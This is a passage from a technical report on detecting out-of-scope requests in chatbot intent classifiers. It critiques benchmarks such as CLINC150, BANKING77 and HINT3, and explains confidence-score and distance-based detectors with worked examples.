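Choosing the held-out intents at random makes scores depend partly on the draw, especially when a dataset has few intents. On SNIPS, across five random draws, the plain classifier's F1 was 81.6%, plus or minus 7.7 points. A draw may remove an intent but leave the most similar one in training, or it may remove both. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues deliberately removed confusable intents for CLINC-Single-Domain-OOS, but removed intents at random for BANKING77-OOS.

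Pooling all the removed intents into one class can hide a serious failure. When 25% of BANKING77's intents are known, the other 58 intents and their 2,320 test questions share the label "unknown". A detector that accepted every question from one of those 58 intents as known would lose less than two points of recall on the unknown class, even if that intent were the one for reporting a stolen card.

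Removed intents also may not resemble what users ask for. Larson and colleagues object that removed intents form a small set of coherent classes, whereas their own out-of-scope queries cover a broad range. Developers considered the intents in a dataset worth supporting, but many of the requests that a live system can't serve are one-offs.

Researchers often combine removed intents with CLINC150's original out-of-scope queries, but in different proportions, so two papers can report scores on CLINC150 from quite different tests. In the original test, 1,000 of 5,500 queries are out of scope, or 18%. Qian and colleagues also removed 37 intents, which raised the share to 38%. The test set that Zhang, Xu and Lin used has 5,700 queries. If it consists of the 4,500 in-scope queries and all 1,200 out-of-scope ones, as the total suggests, the unknown share is about 41% with three quarters of the intents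 known and 80% with one quarter known. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) also moves all 1,200 out-of-scope queries into the test set, because its method trains without them.

### Requests from deployed systems

For *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) collected the first messages that users sent over 15 days to three live chatbots: SOFMattress, for a mattress seller; Curekart, for a seller of fitness supplements; and Powerplay11, for an online gaming company. Specialists wrote the training questions after studying past customer questions. They wrote no out-of-scope examples because the range of such requests is endless.

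*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) adds three datasets assembled at Amazon. ALC and ADP come from a deployed shopping assistant, and OADP comes from a question-and-answer forum. Some of these messages have more than one intent, which neither CLINC150 nor the usual held-out test allows.

| Dataset | Intents | In-scope messages | Out-of-scope messages | Out-of-scope share |
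|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 21 | 231 | 166 | 42% |
| Curekart | 28 | 452 | 539 | 54% |
| Powerplay11 | 59 | 275 | 708 | 72% |
| ALC | 8 | 338 | 128 | 27% |
| ADP | 13 | 803 | 91 | 10% |
| OADP | 13 | 430 | 56 | 12% |

The out-of-scope share ranges from a tenth to almost three quarters, so no single benchmark proportion could be realistic for every system. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) put the Powerplay11 share at about 68%, though the original counts give 72%. They argue that this high share makes a rival method look better than it is, since the method had an out-of-scope recall of 95% there but an in-scope accuracy of only 41%.

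A system that rejected every message would be 72% accurate on Powerplay11. The systems that Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues tested did about as well, with a best accuracy in the low 70s on the three chatbots. They therefore also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for a system that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect one. The best values were between 0.4 and 0.6.

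The systems also had trouble with supported requests. Even with the threshold so low that they rejected little, the best in-scope accuracy was 84.0% on Curekart, 73.5% on SOFMattress and 66.5% on Powerplay11. Similar systems exceed 90% on CLINC150. The specialists' training questions did not cover everything that real customers type.

Many of the out-of-scope messages in HINT3 are close to supported intents. During a lockdown, a customer asked a mattress seller "Covid19 how can you deliver". All four chatbot platforms in the test matched this to the intent for checking whether the company delivers to a given postal code. On Powerplay11, a complaint that the app shows the wrong balance belongs to the intent for chatting with an agent, but a complaint that the app stops responding is out of scope. This difference comes from how the developers divided up the work, not from the language of the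 messages. Two annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of the labels before domain experts settled the conflicts.

HINT3 also labels any message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out of scope. Under this report's definition, a customer who asks for a mattress price in a mix of two languages is making an in-scope request in an unusual form. A detector gets credit for rejecting this request, so part of its score measures how well it recognizes unfamiliar language.

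More recent data from live systems is mostly private. Zaera and colleagues annotated 6,492 real utterances with 42 intents from a system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day, but they describe their dataset, BookData, as internal. Arora, Jain and Merugu said they planned to release their datasets after approval. *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026) describes work for Axya, a manufacturing procurement company that can't share its customers' conversations for legal and privacy reasons. The researchers used BANKING77 instead and added artificial noise to imitate real messages. This noise can reproduce typing errors, but not the requests procurement customers would make for unsupported services.

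### Errors in the labels

Some test labels are wrong. In CLINC150, Löwe and Silcock found "give me the weather forecast for today" among the out-of-scope queries, although the dataset has a weather intent, so a system that correctly recognizes the request is scored as making a false acceptance. They also found three queries about a lost school report card under the intent for reporting a lost bank card, and five requests to change the name on an account under the intent for changing a PIN. A system that rejects these is scored as making a false rejection. Löwe and Silcock give examples but no error rate, so they don't show how much the errors change the overall score.

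Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, searched the dataset's 10,003 training questions for label errors. They first trained a classifier and used its predictions on questions outside its training data to flag 965 questions with suspicious labels. They then flagged 590 questions by looking for pairs with very similar embeddings but different labels. The two searches flagged 1,428 questions in total, or 14%, including 127 that both flagged.

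When Ying and Thomas removed all the questions flagged as possible labeling errors, a classifier's F1 rose from 87.8% to 92.0%. Their method itself produced part of that gain, because they also removed the questions from the test portions, and a similar classifier had helped to choose them. Some of the flagged questions may also be correctly labeled but hard.

Such overlaps are especially harmful in the held-out-intent protocol. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" has the label "card arrival", while "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" has the label "card delivery estimate". If half the intents are known, a random draw will keep only one of these two about half the time. The detector must then accept one question and reject the other, though they mean the same thing. The benchmark thus creates the overlap that makes detection unlearnable in the theorems of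 Fang and colleagues.

### Unknown requests in the tuning data

Researchers differ in how they set a detector's threshold. Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on the HINT3 test data and reported all the results to show the best each system could do. This gives a fair upper limit on performance, but a developer has to choose a threshold without knowing the correct labels for future messages.

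Larson and colleagues set their threshold on separate validation data, which included 100 out-of-scope queries. This is sounder, but it assumes that a developer has such queries and that future ones will be similar. The SNIPS test by Gangal and colleagues makes a stronger assumption, because its validation data contained examples of the same removed intents that appeared in the test. The threshold for F1 was therefore suited to those particular unknowns. This problem doesn't affect AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

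Xu and colleagues used some out-of-scope samples to set the width of their boundaries, and chose a narrower width for CLINC150 than for the other two datasets. They argue that this did not influence the results because those samples were distributed differently from the test samples. But the samples still gave their method information that a detector trained only on supported requests would lack.

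Zhang, Xu and Lin avoided the problem by allowing no unknown examples for tuning, so they gave the softmax baseline a fixed threshold of 0.5 and left OpenMax at its default settings. The baseline's 13% F1 on the unknown class of StackOverflow therefore reflects the choice of threshold as well as the quality of the scores. Such a comparison tends to favor a method that learns its own boundary over one with an arbitrary threshold.

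Arora, Jain and Merugu searched for good settings and reported the best results on their validation data. Choosing settings and scoring them on the same messages generally makes results look better than they would on new messages, particularly with only 56 out-of-scope messages, as in OADP.

### Single messages, mostly in English

Nearly all of these tests present one message at a time. According to its public notes, every CLINC150 query is in English and has a single intent, and HINT3 includes only the first message of a conversation. Later messages are often harder to interpret alone. *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023) describes a set of banking conversations in which a customer says "I need to make a deposit like now", which makes full sense only with the surrounding dialogue. In the same set, 63% of the utterances used in the study belonged to none of the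 labeled intents, mostly because they were everyday conversation unrelated to banking, so a detector that treated each one as an unsupported request would frequently interrupt the conversation.

There are a few exceptions. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) uses scenes from television shows, with 30 supported intents. It also uses 29 conversations between people and a receptionist robot in a hospital, with eight supported intents. In these settings, a speaker may be addressing another person instead of the system. The hospital set is too small for fine comparisons, and scripted television dialogue may not reflect what people say to machines.

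### Data that a model may already have seen

The CLINC150 files, including the test queries and their labels, are in a public online repository. A language model's web training data may include them, in which case a high score could partly reflect memorization. When Arora, Jain and Merugu tested language models on public datasets, they replaced the intent names with random labels so that the models could not exploit the names, but this does not prevent a model from recalling queries that were in its training data.

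Pretraining also weakens the held-out-intent protocol, even when no test data has leaked. Deleting "card arrival" from the training set removes it from the classifier's examples, but the encoder's pretraining text probably included many questions about late bank cards. This exposure helps a bank whose customers ask about ordinary things, but a BANKING77 score may overestimate performance for a company whose product names and procedures appear nowhere in public text.

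## Confidence scores and rejection thresholds

The softmax threshold used as a baseline on these benchmarks is the simplest kind of detector. It needs only a confidence score from an existing intent classifier, with no second model and no out-of-scope requests for training.

### The largest probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest softmax probability as the score. The system accepts a request if

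$$\max_k \, p_k \ge t$$

and rejects it otherwise, where *t* is the threshold. A request that resembles one intent's training examples should raise that intent's score well above the others, whereas an unfamiliar request should match several intents about equally badly. The question about the weather in Madrid had a top probability of 60%, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject it.

A rejection threshold can work even if the probabilities are inaccurate, as long as unknown inputs usually score lower than known ones. The digit classifier that gave random noise an average probability of 91% still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most real digits scored even higher. On text, a classifier trained on 40 news subjects separated them from 12 other subjects with an AUROC of 95%, but one trained on 15 online discussion groups had an AUROC of only 75% against five others.

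### A separate decision for each intent

Softmax makes the intents compete for a fixed total of 100%. Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC*, replaced it with a separate yes-or-no decision for each intent. A sigmoid function turns each score into a probability without reference to the other scores:

$$q_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_k}}$$

During training, examples of intent *k* count as "yes" and examples of all other known intents count as "no". The probabilities need not add up to 100%, so a weather question can get 5% for every intent. DOC rejects a request if every *q<sub>k</sub>* is below the threshold for its intent. Otherwise it chooses the intent with the highest probability.

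DOC sets these thresholds without any unknown examples. It treats the probabilities of an intent's own training examples as the lower half of a bell curve centered on 1, adds a mirror image of each point above 1, and calculates the standard deviation *σ<sub>k</sub>*. The threshold is

$$t_k = \max(0.5,\; 1 - 3\sigma_k)$$

With a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.85. With 0.2, the formula gives 0.4, so DOC uses 0.5 instead.

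Shu and colleagues tested DOC on sorting documents in a newsgroup collection by topic. When a quarter of the topics were known, replacing a fixed threshold of 0.5 with the fitted thresholds raised macro F1 from 75.9% to 82.3%. When three quarters were known, macro F1 fell slightly, from 87.4% to 86.2%. *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (2018) also warns that the fitted thresholds improve rejection but may lower performance on known classes.

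DOC does not consistently outperform softmax at detecting unknown intents. Zhang, Xu and Lin tested both methods with the same BERT encoder. With a quarter of BANKING77's intents known, DOC's F1 on the unknown class was 61%, compared with 41% for softmax at a threshold of 0.5. On StackOverflow with three quarters known, DOC scored 17% and softmax 34%.

### Entropy and energy

The largest probability ignores how the rest of the total is distributed. Suppose a classifier with 150 intents gives its top intent 60%. If a single other intent has the remaining 40%, the user may have made an ambiguous request for one of two supported services. If the 40% is spread evenly over the other 149 intents, the request is more likely to be out of scope. Entropy distinguishes the two cases:

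$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 2.67 in the second. A system that uses this score rejects requests whose entropy is too high.

Entropy still depends only on the probabilities, so it can't detect that a request matches every intent badly. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the raw scores instead. They call it energy, after a quantity in physics, and it is low for familiar inputs. It is easier to work with its negative, which is high for familiar inputs:

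$$-E = \log \sum_k e^{s_k}$$

The table shows three confidence scores for the weather question, whose raw scores were 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3. For comparison, it also shows them for a garbled request for a balance, which matches all three intents better, with raw scores of 6.2, 5.4 and 4.7.

| | Weather question | Garbled balance request |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 60% | 60% |
| Entropy | 0.93 | 0.93 |
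| Negative energy | 1.71 | 6.71 |

The first two scores are the same for both requests, but negative energy differs by five, as does every raw score. A negative energy threshold of 4 would reject the weather question and accept the balance request.

Negative energy equals the largest raw score minus the logarithm of the largest probability. When several intents match a request about equally well, its negative energy rises but its largest probability falls. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared negative energy, the largest probability and the largest raw score on image networks. Energy accepted the fewest unknown images with one network, and the largest raw score accepted the fewest with another.

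On a standard image benchmark, Liu and colleagues reduced average FPR95 from 51% to 33% by scoring inputs with energy instead of the largest probability. Average AUROC rose by only one percentage point, and it fell on two of the six sets of unknown images. They argue that, in theory, energy reflects how likely an input is to occur. The classifier's training gives only weak support for this, because adding the same amount to all of an input's raw scores changes its energy but not the training loss. Energy therefore works to the extent that training happens to give familiar inputs higher scores overall.

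*Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) reports that on the intent dataset CLINC150, energy had an F1 of 70% on the out-of-scope class, compared with 45% for the largest probability. But in *Distribution Calibration for Out-of-Domain Detection with Bayesian Approximation* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022), largely the same team reported an F1 of 50% for the largest probability on the same dataset, and 68% for entropy. They attribute entropy's lead to its use of the whole distribution, though some of it may come from the choice of thresholds, which F1 depends on. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a score that ranks inputs exactly as entropy does and found that its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, closely followed that of the largest probability.

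### Disagreement between repeated predictions

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network at each step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that it can also be used to estimate a network's uncertainty with relatively little computation. In Monte Carlo dropout, the system leaves dropout on, runs the same request through the network many times, and compares the predictions.

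Suppose three runs on one request give these probabilities:

| | Balance | Transfer | Lost card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Run 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Run 3 | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| Average | 35% | 32% | 33% |

Each run gives one intent a high probability, but that intent varies across runs, so the largest average probability is only 35%. The system can apply a threshold to this average or measure the variation directly. Arora, Jain and Merugu use the variance across runs to decide which requests to send to a language model. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* uses the standard deviation across five separately trained models for the same purpose.

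In the dropout study by Wu and colleagues, averaging the probabilities from 100 runs raised F1 on CLINC150's out-of-scope class from 50% to 70% when the score was the largest probability, but only from 68% to 72% when it was entropy. Repeated runs often agree on the same wrong intent, and the averaged probabilities for out-of-scope requests did not become even across the intents, although the method's theory predicts that they should. On a scale where 0 is an even split over the 150 intents and 5.01 is complete certainty about one, these requests averaged 3.63 after one run and still 2.24 after 1,000.

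Wu and colleagues say that ten runs increase computing time by only 0.41%, from 240.00 to 240.98 seconds. Almost all of that time must be fixed overhead, since 1,000 runs took only 388 seconds. The relative increase could be much larger for a live assistant that processes one message at a time. On the IBM platform that Qian and colleagues describe, all the language-understanding components together have 10 milliseconds to produce their predictions.

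### Calibration is not detection

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that many networks of the time were poorly calibrated, with confidence well above their accuracy. They measured this with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size.

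Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a temperature *T* before applying softmax. Developers choose the *T* that makes the correct labels in a validation set most probable. With *T* = 2, the weather question's top probability falls from 60% to 47%. Temperature scaling reduced a newsgroup classifier's calibration error from 8.0% to 4.1% without changing any of its predicted labels. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature always increases entropy. They also warn that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the validation set, the procedure pushes the temperature toward zero and makes the classifier more confident. This could easily happen when the validation set contains only a few easy requests.

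A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on in-scope requests and still be useless for detecting out-of-scope ones. Suppose it gives 600 in-scope requests a confidence of 95% and gets 570 right, and gives another 400 a confidence of 70% and gets 280 right. Its calibration error is zero. Now suppose 100 out-of-scope requests arrive and all get 95%. They tie with 600 of the in-scope requests and score higher than the other 400, so AUROC is 30% with ties counted as half, which is worse than guessing. The calibration error didn't reflect this problem because it was measured only on in-scope requests. When the out-of-scope requests are included, only 570 of the 700 predictions made with 95% confidence are correct, or 81%.

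Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that validation and test data come from the same distribution, but unsupported requests break that assumption. The digit classifier was far too confident on random noise, though its confidence scores still ranked noise below digits fairly well.

Temperature can still affect detection. With three or more intents, changing it can change which of two requests has the higher top probability, though this never happens with only two intents. In an image comparison in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), temperature scaling raised the average AUROC of the top probability from 81.6% to 83.4%. A developer who changes the temperature must also reset the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the system would accept the weather question before scaling and reject it afterward.

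### Choosing the threshold

The simplest rejection threshold is a fixed value. Qian and colleagues set a default of 0.2 on their platform because a fixed threshold reduces maintenance and few chatbot designers try to tune it. This approach relies on a given score meaning much the same in every chatbot, which is not true of softmax scores. With only two intents, the top softmax score is always at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 can never reject anything. Designers also use the scores in other rules, such as when to ask a follow-up question, so Qian and colleagues checked a new detector's effect on live traffic before releasing it. The top confidence changed by less than 10% for more than 85% of queries.

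A developer who has some out-of-scope examples can try many thresholds on validation data and keep the one that performs best, as Larson and colleagues did for CLINC150. This method assumes that future out-of-scope requests will resemble the collected ones and make up about the same share of all requests as they do in the validation data.

The third option uses only in-scope data. The developer scores 1,000 supported requests that the classifier did not train on and sets the threshold so that 50 of them fall below it. The false rejection rate should be about 5% if real customers' requests are phrased much like the validation examples. The developer cannot tell from this data how many out-of-scope requests the system will accept.

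*DROID* chooses its threshold by searching for the value that gives the highest validation accuracy on in-scope requests. Rejecting an in-scope request is always an error, so raising the threshold can never increase this accuracy, and a threshold of zero is always among the best. The search therefore needs another rule to break ties, such as choosing the highest threshold that rejects no correctly classified requests.

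The best threshold depends on the mix of supported and out-of-scope requests. Suppose a strict threshold rejects 90% of out-of-scope requests and 20% of supported ones, while a lenient threshold rejects 70% and 5%. The table shows the total number of false acceptances and false rejections for 10,000 requests.

| Out-of-scope share | Errors with strict threshold | Errors with lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
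| 50% | 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 | 1,500 + 250 = 1,750 |
| 10% | 100 + 1,800 = 1,900 | 300 + 450 = 750 |

A developer who tuned on the first mix would choose the strict threshold, which makes two and a half times as many errors as necessary on the second. These totals count both types of error equally, although one may be more serious for a real business. The types of request also matter, because a threshold tuned on far out-of-scope requests may accept many near ones.

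### When out-of-scope requests are rare

As in the held-out-intent tests, OOS precision falls as out-of-scope requests become rarer. If their share is *π*, OOS recall is *r* and the false rejection rate is *f*, then

$$\text{OOS precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

The next table again uses 10,000 requests, with an OOS recall of 70% and a false rejection rate of 5%. The first row uses the out-of-scope share of Curekart, one of the live chatbots in HINT3.

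| Out-of-scope share | Correct rejections | False rejections | OOS precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 3,780 | 230 | 94% |
| 10% | 700 | 450 | 61% |
| 2% | 140 | 490 | 22% |

When 2% of requests are out of scope, almost four out of five rejections are of requests the system supports. Precision falls below half once the out-of-scope share drops below about 6.7%. A benchmark with many out-of-scope requests can therefore make a detector look far more precise than it will be in use.

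AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on the proportion of out-of-scope requests. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test with 40 known news subjects, about 7% of the documents were on unknown subjects. AUROC was 95%, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision at different levels of recall, was only 60% for the unknown subjects.

Low precision also occurs in practice. Zaera and colleagues tested a version of their system in which a fine-tuned language model made every final decision. On messages from a deployed assistant, it had an out-of-scope recall of 69.8% and a precision of 50.8%, so almost half of its rejections were wrong.

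### Simple scores as baselines today

Better encoders have made the largest probability a much stronger baseline for intents. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested it on CLINC150 with several networks. AUROC was 90.9% with an older recurrent network and 97.1% with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Replacing the largest probability with a distance-based score raised RoBERTa's AUROC only to 98.4%, but it substantially reduced false acceptances, with FPR95 falling from 12.5% to 7.3%.

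Most of the recent comparisons use images. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the largest probability had an average AUROC of 81.6% over five sets of unknown images, compared with 84.0% for energy, 84.3% for the largest raw score, and 87.2% for ReAct, a more elaborate method. On the hardest set, however, ReAct hardly improved on the largest probability, scoring 73.0% against 72.1%. *CORE* (2026) found that scores based on the classifier's raw output were the most consistent across types of network. It also notes that these scores can't detect an unknown input that produces confident output, as images close in meaning to the known classes often do.

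*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that elaborate alternatives rarely outperformed simple confidence scores in careful evaluations of detecting a classifier's mistakes. Detecting unknown classes is a different task. For unknown documents, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) still used the largest probability and energy as its main scores, and two further scores did not change its conclusions.

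AUROC is lower on messages from live chatbots than on CLINC150. On HINT3, Qian and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 77.0% when they used its highest confidence as the score. With the threshold set to accept 95% of supported requests, it also accepted 74% of the out-of-scope ones. Their own method, which lowers the confidence for requests far from any training example, raised AUROC to 82.8% but still accepted 71% of out-of-scope requests.

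## Distances and learned boundaries around known intents

Confidence scores come from the last step of a classifier, after it has compared a request with each supported intent. Other detectors measure how far the request's embedding lies from those of the training examples. They can reject a request that is far from all of these examples, even when the classifier scores one intent well above the rest.

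### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest version averages the embeddings of each intent's training examples to get a central point, the centroid. It then measures the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from a new request to the closest centroid. But supported requests may vary a lot in some directions of the embedding space and hardly at all in others, and Euclidean distance treats every direction alike. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Podolskiy and colleagues use its squared form:

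$$d(x) = \min_c \,(\psi(x)-\mu_c)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\psi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here *ψ*(*x*) is the embedding of request *x*, *μ<sub>c</sub>* is the centroid of intent *c*, and the covariance matrix *Σ* records how training examples vary around the centroids of their own intents. All intents share one matrix because a separate matrix for each would have about 295,000 distinct entries for a 768-dimensional embedding, far too many to estimate from 100 examples. The system rejects a request if its distance from the closest centroid exceeds a threshold.

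Suppose an embedding has two dimensions that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25 among supported requests. A request two units from the centroid along the first dimension scores 2²/4 = 1. A request two units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16, although its Euclidean distance is the same.

In tests by Podolskiy and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance did far better than Euclidean distance, but it needed a good encoder. On SNIPS with three quarters of the data in scope, replacing softmax confidence with Mahalanobis distance raised RoBERTa's AUROC from 95.3% to 97.6% but lowered that of an older convolutional network from 93.7% to 87.1%.

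The geometry of the embeddings may explain this. After fine-tuning on CLINC150, RoBERTa placed the 150 intent centroids almost at right angles to one another and at nearly equal distances from the origin, with each intent's examples close to their centroid. Supported requests therefore varied mainly along about 150 directions and very little along the hundreds of others. Out-of-scope requests varied more along those other directions, and dividing by the small variance there magnifies the difference. For example, a deviation of 0.5 in a direction with a variance of 0.01 adds 0.5²/0.01 = 25 to the score. Neither the convolutional network nor RoBERTa before fine-tuning showed this pattern.

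A variant called marginal Mahalanobis distance ignores the intent labels and measures from a single center for all supported requests. It performed about as well as the original, and its performance dropped less when training data was scarce. This fits the explanation above, since a request can stand out in the unused directions whichever intent it resembles most. The detector will accept an out-of-scope request that resembles a supported one in those directions too. For example, Podolskiy and colleagues' detector accepted "read my friend's text message" because CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages.

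### Nearest neighbors and local density

A centroid represents an intent poorly if its examples form several separate groups, with the average falling in the empty space between them. Nearest-neighbor detection avoids averaging by storing the embedding of every training example. If *x*<sub>(*k*)</sub> is the *k*-th closest training example to a request *x*, the score is

$$d_k(x) = \lVert \psi(x) - \psi(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

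The system rejects the request if this distance is above a threshold. With *k* = 1, a single mislabeled training example can cause the system to accept an unsupported request. A larger *k* guards against this, but it can cause false rejections for an intent with few examples.

A single threshold also suits some intents better than others. A distance of 0.6 may be normal for an intent that customers phrase in many ways but very unusual for one they nearly always phrase in similar ways. The local outlier factor (LOF) adjusts for this by comparing the density of examples around a request with the density around its neighbors. *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss* (Lin and Xu, 2019) used LOF to detect unknown intents.

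The calculation starts with a smoothed distance between a request *A* and a neighbor *B*, which is never smaller than *B*'s distance to its own *k*-th nearest neighbor:

$$\text{reach}_k(A,B) = \max\{k\text{-dist}(B),\; d(A,B)\}$$

The local density of *A* is the inverse of its average smoothed distance to its *k* nearest neighbors, the set *N<sub>k</sub>*(*A*):

$$\text{lrd}_k(A) = \frac{|N_k(A)|}{\sum_{B \in N_k(A)} \text{reach}_k(A,B)}$$

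LOF is the average density of the neighbors divided by the density of *A*:

$$\text{LOF}_k(A) = \frac{1}{|N_k(A)|}\sum_{B \in N_k(A)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(B)}{\text{lrd}_k(A)}$$

Suppose a request's average smoothed distance to its neighbors is 0.6. If each of those neighbors has an average smoothed distance of 0.2 to its own neighbors, the request has a local outlier factor (LOF) of 3 and is probably out of scope. If their averages are also 0.6, the LOF is 1 and the request looks normal.

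### Training that tightens the clusters

These scores work best when each intent forms a compact cluster with empty space around it. Ordinary softmax training doesn't require this, because the loss is close to zero once an example scores clearly higher for its own intent than for any other, however far it lies from the other examples of that intent. The clusters can therefore stay wide, and an unsupported request may land inside one.

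Lin and Xu therefore trained their encoder with large-margin cosine loss, a method from face recognition. It scales every embedding and every intent's weight vector to length 1, so that the score for intent *j* depends only on the angle *θ<sub>j</sub>* between them. It then subtracts a margin *m* from the score of the correct intent *y*:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

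Lin and Xu set the margin to 0.35 and the scaling factor *s* to 30. Suppose an example has a cosine of 0.7 with its own intent and 0.5 with the only other intent. Without the margin, the correct intent gets a probability of 99.8%, and the example contributes almost nothing to further training. The margin lowers the first cosine to 0.35, which reduces the probability to 1.1% and gives a loss of 4.5. Training then keeps moving the example toward its own intent until the first cosine exceeds the second by more than the margin.

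With half the SNIPS intents known, this change raised Lin and Xu's F1 for unknown-intent detection from 69.4% to 84.1%. On ATIS, a collection of airline requests, F1 rose only from 61.8% to 63.4%, and with three quarters of the intents known, F1 was just 39.6%. Lin and Xu attribute the poor results to the similarity of the ATIS intents, which all concern flights.

Contrastive training compares examples directly with one another instead of with a weight vector for each intent. Its triplet form uses an example *a*, another example *p* of the same intent, and an example *n* of a different intent:

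$$L = \max\{0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\}$$

The loss is zero only when *n* is farther from *a* than *p* is, by at least the margin. Training therefore adjusts the same distances that the detector later uses. In *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018) found that metric learning, the general category this training belongs to, gave images a better embedding space for detection than softmax training did.

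Triplet loss has no clear advantage over margin loss for intents. Lorenc, Gargiani and colleagues (2022) compared the two using the same encoder and detector in *Metric Learning and Adaptive Boundary for Out-of-Domain Detection*. With half of CLINC150's intents known, F1 on the unknown class was 89.0% with triplet loss and 88.9% with margin loss. With three quarters of BANKING77's intents known, it was 66.8% with triplet loss and 73.1% with margin loss.

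Some versions let an intent keep several clusters. KNN-contrastive learning does this by pulling each example only toward its nearest neighbors of the same intent. Xu and colleagues report that, with a quarter of the intents known, it had an F1 of 93.6% on CLINC150's unknown class but only 15.3% on StackOverflow's.

### The adaptive decision boundary

A distance still needs a threshold. Zhang, Xu and Lin designed the adaptive decision boundary (ADB) to learn a separate threshold for each intent without any unknown examples. They first fine-tune BERT with ordinary softmax training and compute the centroid *c<sub>k</sub>* of each intent from its *n<sub>k</sub>* training embeddings *z<sub>i</sub>*:

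$$c_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i = k} z_i$$

They then draw a ball around each centroid. Its radius Δ<sub>*k*</sub> must be positive, so training adjusts an unrestricted number *a<sub>k</sub>* and converts it with a function called softplus:

$$\Delta_k = \log(1 + e^{a_k})$$

If *a<sub>k</sub>* is −0.2, for instance, the radius is 0.6. For an example outside its intent's ball, the loss is its distance from the centroid minus the radius. For an example inside, it is the radius minus the distance. Both cases equal the absolute gap, so the boundary loss over *N* examples is

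$$L_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\, \lVert z_i - c_{y_i}\rVert - \Delta_{y_i} \big|$$

Zhang, Xu and Lin describe this loss as a balance between the empirical risk of excluding known requests and open space risk. With the embeddings fixed, however, the best radius is the median distance. Widening a ball slightly reduces the loss by the same amount for every example outside it and increases the loss by that amount for every example inside, so the two effects cancel when equal numbers lie on each side. The best radius doesn't depend on how far away the outside examples are, and the loss contains no information about where unknown requests might fall.

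Suppose an intent has five training examples at distances 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.6 from its centroid. A radius of 0.6, the median, gives gaps of 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 1.0, so the loss, their mean, is 0.32. Widening the radius to 0.9 to include a fourth example raises the loss to 0.38. A radius of 1.6 would include all five but give a loss of 0.80.

At test time, the system rejects a request that lies outside every ball. Otherwise it assigns the request to the intent with the nearest centroid.

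ADB accepts most known requests, even though a median radius should leave about half of each intent's examples outside their own ball. With three quarters of BANKING77's intents known, the test has 2,320 known questions and 760 unknown ones, and ADB got 81.1% of all the questions right, or about 2,497. At most 760 of these were unknown questions, so it accepted and correctly labeled at least 1,737 known ones, or 75%. Its F1 on the unknown class raises that minimum to roughly 83%.

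The cause of this is unclear. Overlapping balls could explain part of it, because a request outside its own intent's ball may lie inside a neighbor's larger one. But a successor to ADB that checks only the ball around the nearest centroid also has an accuracy of 81.1% on the same test. Zhang, Xu and Lin say that the radius grows until the ball contains most of the known examples, but this does not follow from their loss if the distances stay fixed. The distances may have been larger while the system learned the radii than at test time, for example if dropout was still on.

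The learned-boundary scores in the earlier BANKING77 comparison are ADB's, and they were a large advance when they appeared. With a quarter of the intents known, ADB's F1 on the unknown class was 84.6%, about twice that of the softmax threshold. Lin and Xu's method scored 70.4% with the same BERT encoder. With three quarters known, ADB scored 66.5% and Lin and Xu's method 58.5%.

### Changing the embeddings or the radius

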